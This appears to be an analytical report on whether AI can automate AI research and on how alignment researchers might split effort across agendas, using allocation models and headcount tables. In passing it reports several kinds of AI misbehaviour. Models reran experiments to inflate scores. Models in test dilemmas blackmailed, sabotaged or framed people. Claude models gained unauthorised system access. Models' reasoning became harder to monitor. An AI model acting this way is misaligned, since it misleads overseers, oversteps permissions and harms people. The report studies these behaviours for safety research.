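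### Whether AI will speed up the search

All these waiting times would shrink if AI systems could find new ideas themselves. To test whether they can, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human technique. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little more than a score for each attempt. In the newer method, the model also gets detailed feedback, such as an error message from its code. The model uses this feedback to re-estimate how likely each piece of its original attempt should have been, then trains on the revised estimates. The technique combines reinforcement learning with self-distillation, so it is arguably a recombination,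 and the test didn't require a new principle.

Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

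Two newer models failed to match the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several poor experiments. Both having a good idea and carrying it out were therefore difficult. However, Owen and Bye tested only one technique, and they say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

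Other tests support the same conclusion. When the AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small model faster, none produced a fundamentally new method. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that generated its own ideas and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. But the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so passing review shows competence rather than unusual originality.

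AI's results in mathematics in 2026, including the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, are much more impressive, but mathematics is a favourable case. A proof checker gives a definite answer with little computing, and running it again won't make a false proof pass. Testing a training method takes many hours of computing, and the results vary by chance, which is how both of Owen and Bye's models made weak methods look better. Mathematicians had also already stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, whereas nobody can yet say precisely what general AI lacks. AI may therefore find a missing idea sooner if researchers can state what is missing as a problem with a quick, reliable test.

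People still make many of the choices that matter for finding new ideas. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which leaves open who or what will produce the next shift.

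The speed-up at Anthropic has a similar limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A shortage of new ideas would be such a bottleneck, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for a shortage.

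If AI doubled the pace of the search for new paradigms, three years would count as six, and Alexander's 25 per cent would rise to 6 ÷ 15, or 40 per cent. If AI mainly speeds up work with clear answers, such as scaling, refinement and the easier recombinations, the figure would stay closer to 25 per cent.

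## How alignment research should be divided

Alignment researchers have to choose projects before anyone knows which route will lead to general AI. They could study systems like today's, look for theory that would hold for any design, prepare for designs that resemble the brain, or wait.

### Four views of what to work on

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the largest share of alignment research should go to "prosaic" general AI, which would involve no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. The category covers scaling, recombination and probably some new components. Researchers could already describe roughly how such a system would learn, so they could start straight away. He thought the details still to come, such as the exact network design, would not make the alignment problem much easier.

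The argument doesn't require confidence that general AI will be prosaic. Christiano put the chance at only something over 10 per cent, but he expected other kinds of general AI to use many of the same techniques and pose some of the same problems. He also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by knowing the design in advance. Suppose every design needs a completely different alignment method, and the likeliest design has a 25 per cent chance. Researchers who bet on it do, on average, a quarter as much useful work as they would if they knew the answer, so knowing it would make them at most four times as productive. (If the likeliest design had only a 5 per cent chance, the limit would be 20 times, and waiting would look much better.)

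Some researchers thought that nobody could align a prosaic system. Christiano replied that this is very hard to establish, because it requires ruling out every possible solution. Strong evidence for it would still be useful, because if it is true, the world would have to rely on agreements between developers to prevent a catastrophe.

Agent foundations is the study of what makes something an agent and what it would mean for an agent to be aligned. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), researchers in this field want answers that don't depend on what the system runs on. They hope to find out which goals are impossible and which conditions any safe design must meet. A proof about all goal-directed systems would still hold if something else replaced transformers. Researchers on a related agenda, tiling agents, study how a system could modify itself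 without losing its goals, a question that experiments on today's models can't easily settle.

This tradition doesn't assume a particular route to general AI, but it does assume that very different designs have enough in common for useful theorems to cover them all, and that there will be time to turn the theorems into working methods. Engineers may learn little about their own design from a theorem general enough to cover every design. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the centre of this tradition, also planned for a particular route. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a 2016 agenda for general AI that resembles the machine learning systems of the time. Taylor (2016) required that solutions from that work also apply to much more capable systems, so they can't depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

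Steven Byrnes expects general AI to learn in a more brain-like way. Arb Research's entry on this agenda describes the expected design as "a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In this design, one part chooses actions, another estimates how good they are, and a model predicts what will happen next. Human social and moral instincts come partly from particular brain circuits, so Byrnes wants to work out what those circuits do and adapt some of them for AI.

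If Byrnes is right that general AI will have a brain-like design, there is a strong case for starting this research early. People are the only known kind of general intelligence, most of them learn to care about others, and neuroscience takes too long to put off until a brain-like system appears. This view implies that general AI needs a new component, or at least a new combination of reinforcement learning techniques. If language models become general AI first, much of this research will be of little use.

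Robin Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was too early to put much effort into alignment research. He argued that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions. He compared early work on general AI to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Money saved for later would also go further, because at 5 per cent a year it grows about 130-fold over a century.

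Hanson allowed one exception, a scenario in which general AI could appear suddenly and soon be beyond anyone's influence. People would have to prepare early because they wouldn't know when it was coming, so even a chance of 1 in 200 each year would justify some work. He thought this scenario unlikely, and he expected human-level AI to take at least a century, which left plenty of time to wait.

Hanson's conclusion changes if general AI is close. Money invested at 5 per cent a year grows by only 16 per cent in three years. Hanson said that people should build a field "just before" they need it, and if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, that time is now. He also wanted to wait for concrete designs, which today's systems provide. His reasoning now favours work on those systems, but it still counts against studying designs that nobody has built.

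### A model of the choice

These disagreements mostly concern three quantities: how likely each route is, how well an agenda's results would transfer to the system that the route produces, and how much more work would add. With three routes, the calculation for one agenda is

value of more work = (p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + p₃T₃) × m

where p is the probability of each route and T is the agenda's transfer to it, from 0 to 1. The marginal return, m, is what one more researcher would achieve if the results transferred fully.

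In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano describes a calculation that helps with the last term. He takes the share of the future's value that people stand to lose if alignment fails, multiplies it by how strongly that loss responds to effort, and divides by the effort already going in. The result is lower in a crowded field, because one more researcher raises the total effort by 1 per cent in a field of 100 people but by only 0.1 per cent in a field of 1,000.

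The example below takes its probabilities from the worked estimate for general AI. The transfer figures are invented.

| Agenda | Scaling or refinement (21%) | Recombination (45%) | New idea (34%) | Weighted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for today's systems | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Methods for brain-like systems | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Theory for any design | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

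If one more researcher would achieve as much on any of the three agendas, work on today's systems is clearly the best choice. To find where that changes, let q be the probability that general AI needs a new idea, and divide the rest between the other two routes in the same proportion as before. The weighted transfers become:

- 0.70 − 0.50q for today's systems
- 0.17 + 0.23q for brain-like systems
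- 0.30 for theory

Brain-like work overtakes work on today's systems when q reaches about 73 per cent. Theory never comes first.

Now suppose that so many people study today's systems that one more researcher would achieve twice as much on either of the other agendas. Theory then scores 0.60 and becomes the best choice once q passes 19 per cent, until brain-like work overtakes it at 57 per cent. Other reasonable choices in the worked estimate put q between 22 and 49 per cent. Throughout that range, going from equal to doubled returns changes the best choice from today's systems to theory. In this example, finding out how crowded each agenda is would help more in deciding where to work than refining the estimate of q.

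The transfer figures matter just as much. If theory's transfer were 0.2 instead of 0.3, doubling its returns would raise its score to only 0.40, and at 34 per cent today's systems would still score higher.

### Whether the work will finish in time

An agenda helps only if researchers finish before general AI arrives. Suppose general AI would take three years by scaling, five by recombination and ten if it needs a new idea. Suppose also that theory and brain-like methods would each take eight years to become useful. These two agendas would help only if general AI needs a new idea. Theory's score would fall from 0.30 to 0.10 (0.34 × 0.3), and the score for brain-like work would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. Doubling their returns would raise these scores only to 0.20 and 0.27, well below the 0.53 for work on today's systems that finishes within three years.

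Christiano made a similar point in 2016. He guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if general AI arrives within 15 years as it does if it arrives later, because a later arrival gives other people time to do more of the work.

But researchers can't put off a long project until they know the design. If a method takes eight years to develop and general AI arrives three years after the new design appears, researchers who wait for the design will finish five years late. Waiting is especially risky if companies adopt the next paradigm quickly, as Scott Alexander expects. An eight-year project is useful only if general AI is more than eight years away. The most likely reasons for such a delay are that language models fall short or that governments and companies deliberately slow down, so researchers on long projects should plan for those cases.

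AI systems could shorten some of these projects. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment on ten categories of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each category, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable.

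This makes human work less valuable on problems that already have a good benchmark. But a benchmark can only show that a model avoids known failures, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Theory is a mixed case, because a proof checker can confirm a theorem about agents but not whether the theorem's definition of an agent fits any real system.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have already moved towards work with quicker results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to focus on problems that must be solved for general AI to go well. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can check on today's models. One example was a study of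 whether Claude could tell it was being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This makes sense if general AI comes soon from systems like today's, but it leaves fewer people working towards a full understanding of neural networks, which might have helped with more distant designs.

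### What carries over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alignment training carries over to situations it didn't cover. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

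Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of around 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A much smaller set of 3 million tokens did equally well, although it contained no dilemmas for the AI itself. Its examples showed the AI giving thoughtful advice to users who faced difficult choices. Training on this set also improved results on a separate automated audit, whereas training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the danger of training on the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

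Training on documents can also carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

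The safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and it failed to carry over when the model could use software tools. Lindsey writes more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Events in 2026 support Lindsey's caution. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that alignment training had not dealt with a kind of misbehaviour Anthropic already knew about. They can't be used to estimate how often released models would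 behave this way, because Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

The two sets of findings are compatible. What a model learns from the right training data can carry over surprisingly far, but developers can't yet rely on this, and they may not notice a failure until the model is used in a new situation.

### What carries over to new designs

These experiments compare different situations rather than different system designs. Kutasov and colleagues used only Claude models, so we can't tell from their results whether the same training would work on a system that learns differently. Using the model of the choice between agendas requires evidence about new designs, which is much scarcer.

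*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical problems the year before the transformer appeared. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Developers still struggle with it, so researchers who chose it in 2016 picked a problem that outlasted the designs of the day. But a problem can persist even if every solution to it fails, so its persistence doesn't show that work on solutions will carry over to new designs.

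Training from human feedback is a better example because the method itself carried over. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Developers later used it to make language models more helpful, although these had a different design and a very different task. Both kinds of system were neural networks that learned from rewards, so this is evidence about whether methods transfer to new combinations of known techniques, rather than to systems based on a new principle.

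Arb Research lists studies that apply interpretability tools to image generators and to a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. These studies suggest that some tools are useful beyond language models, but they don't test whether a safety method that works on one design also works on another. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same alignment training to an open model that mixes attention and recurrence and to an ordinary transformer of similar ability, then comparing how much each improves in unfamiliar situations.

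Until somebody does, the best guide to transfer is what each method depends on.

| What it depends on | Examples | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Monitoring the steps a model writes before it answers | A model that solves problems without writing the steps down |
| Access to internal activity | Probes, steering, reverse-engineering | A design that represents information differently |
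| Training from feedback or examples | Human feedback, advice on dilemmas, documents about a constitution | A system that learns in another way, or keeps learning after release |
| No particular design | Control, tests of behaviour, agent foundations | An AI that gets around the limits or recognises the tests, or theory too general to use |

A probe is a test for signs of a concept, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. Steering changes that activity to alter the model's behaviour. Researchers who study "high-actuation spaces", a small theoretical agenda, argue that neither method would transfer to a very different kind of hardware, such as chips modelled on the brain. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it on a capable system. Control means limiting and monitoring an AI on the assumption that it may be working against its developers. To use it, developers need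 to know what the AI can do, but much less about how it works.

An alignment method can also fail even if the design of AI systems doesn't change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that depend on readable reasoning may therefore transfer poorly even if general AI comes from scaling. The 0.9 in the example is too high for these methods, though it may be reasonable for methods that use feedback.

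### Where researchers work now

The most recent detailed counts date from 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, and that the number had been growing by about 21 per cent a year. It gives one figure for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Arb Research gives a rough range for each agenda. The table adds up the figures from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* for active organisations in several of its categories.

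| Area | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Arb Research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of language models | 82 | Over 500 on training models to behave well |
| Interpretability | 122 | 100–200 on reverse-engineering alone |
| Tests of AI systems | 100 | Over 100 on tests of capabilities alone |
| Control | 11 | 5–50 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 4 | 10–100 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | No figure |
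| Brain-like systems | 1 | 1–5 |

The counts differ so much partly because Arb Research includes post-training teams at AI companies, many of whose members would not call themselves safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also puts each organisation in a single category. For example, it files all 40 people it counts at Anthropic under interpretability, although some of them work on other things. One commenter pointed out that the author's estimates for past years keep rising as more organisations are discovered, and suggested that the true total could be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

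Both counts still show very few people working on theory or brain-like systems. About 1 per cent of the 600 work on agent foundations. More people worked on it before 2024, when MIRI's research group, counted at ten people, closed and the institute turned to advocacy. Between 7 and 43 people in total work on the other theoretical agendas listed by Arb Research that don't depend on neural networks, such as tiling agents and natural abstractions.

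To compare this with the model, suppose that, before allowing for transfer, a 1 per cent increase in effort is equally productive on every agenda. Under the best division, an extra researcher would be equally valuable on any agenda, so each agenda should get researchers in proportion to its weighted transfer. In the example, this would put 49 per cent of researchers on today's systems, 28 per cent on theory and 23 per cent on brain-like systems.

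The real division is far more lopsided, but under the model it is justified if work on today's systems is much more productive than theory. With 500 people on today's systems and 43 on theory, the former would have to be about 7 times as productive. With the smaller count of 8 theorists, and nearly all of the other 600 people on today's systems, it would have to be about 42 times as productive. In the timing example, these figures fall to roughly 2 and 14 because most of the theory would arrive too late.

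A factor of 2 is easy to believe, since researchers who study today's systems can run an experiment in days and theorists have produced few methods that developers use. A factor of 14 is harder to defend, given how uncertain everyone is about what general AI still needs. Theory and brain-like systems probably need a larger share of the field's researchers than they have now, but far less than the 51 per cent calculated from the model before adjusting for time and productivity.

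Companies need their models to follow instructions in order to sell them, and Arb Research says most of the industry funds training them to do so. Extra money for this training from charities or governments may mostly replace what companies would have spent anyway. It could achieve more by supporting work that companies have less reason to fund, including small amounts of theory and brain-like research. Control is another good candidate because it doesn't depend on a particular design, it can be useful within a year or two, and Arb Research estimates that at most 50 people work on it.
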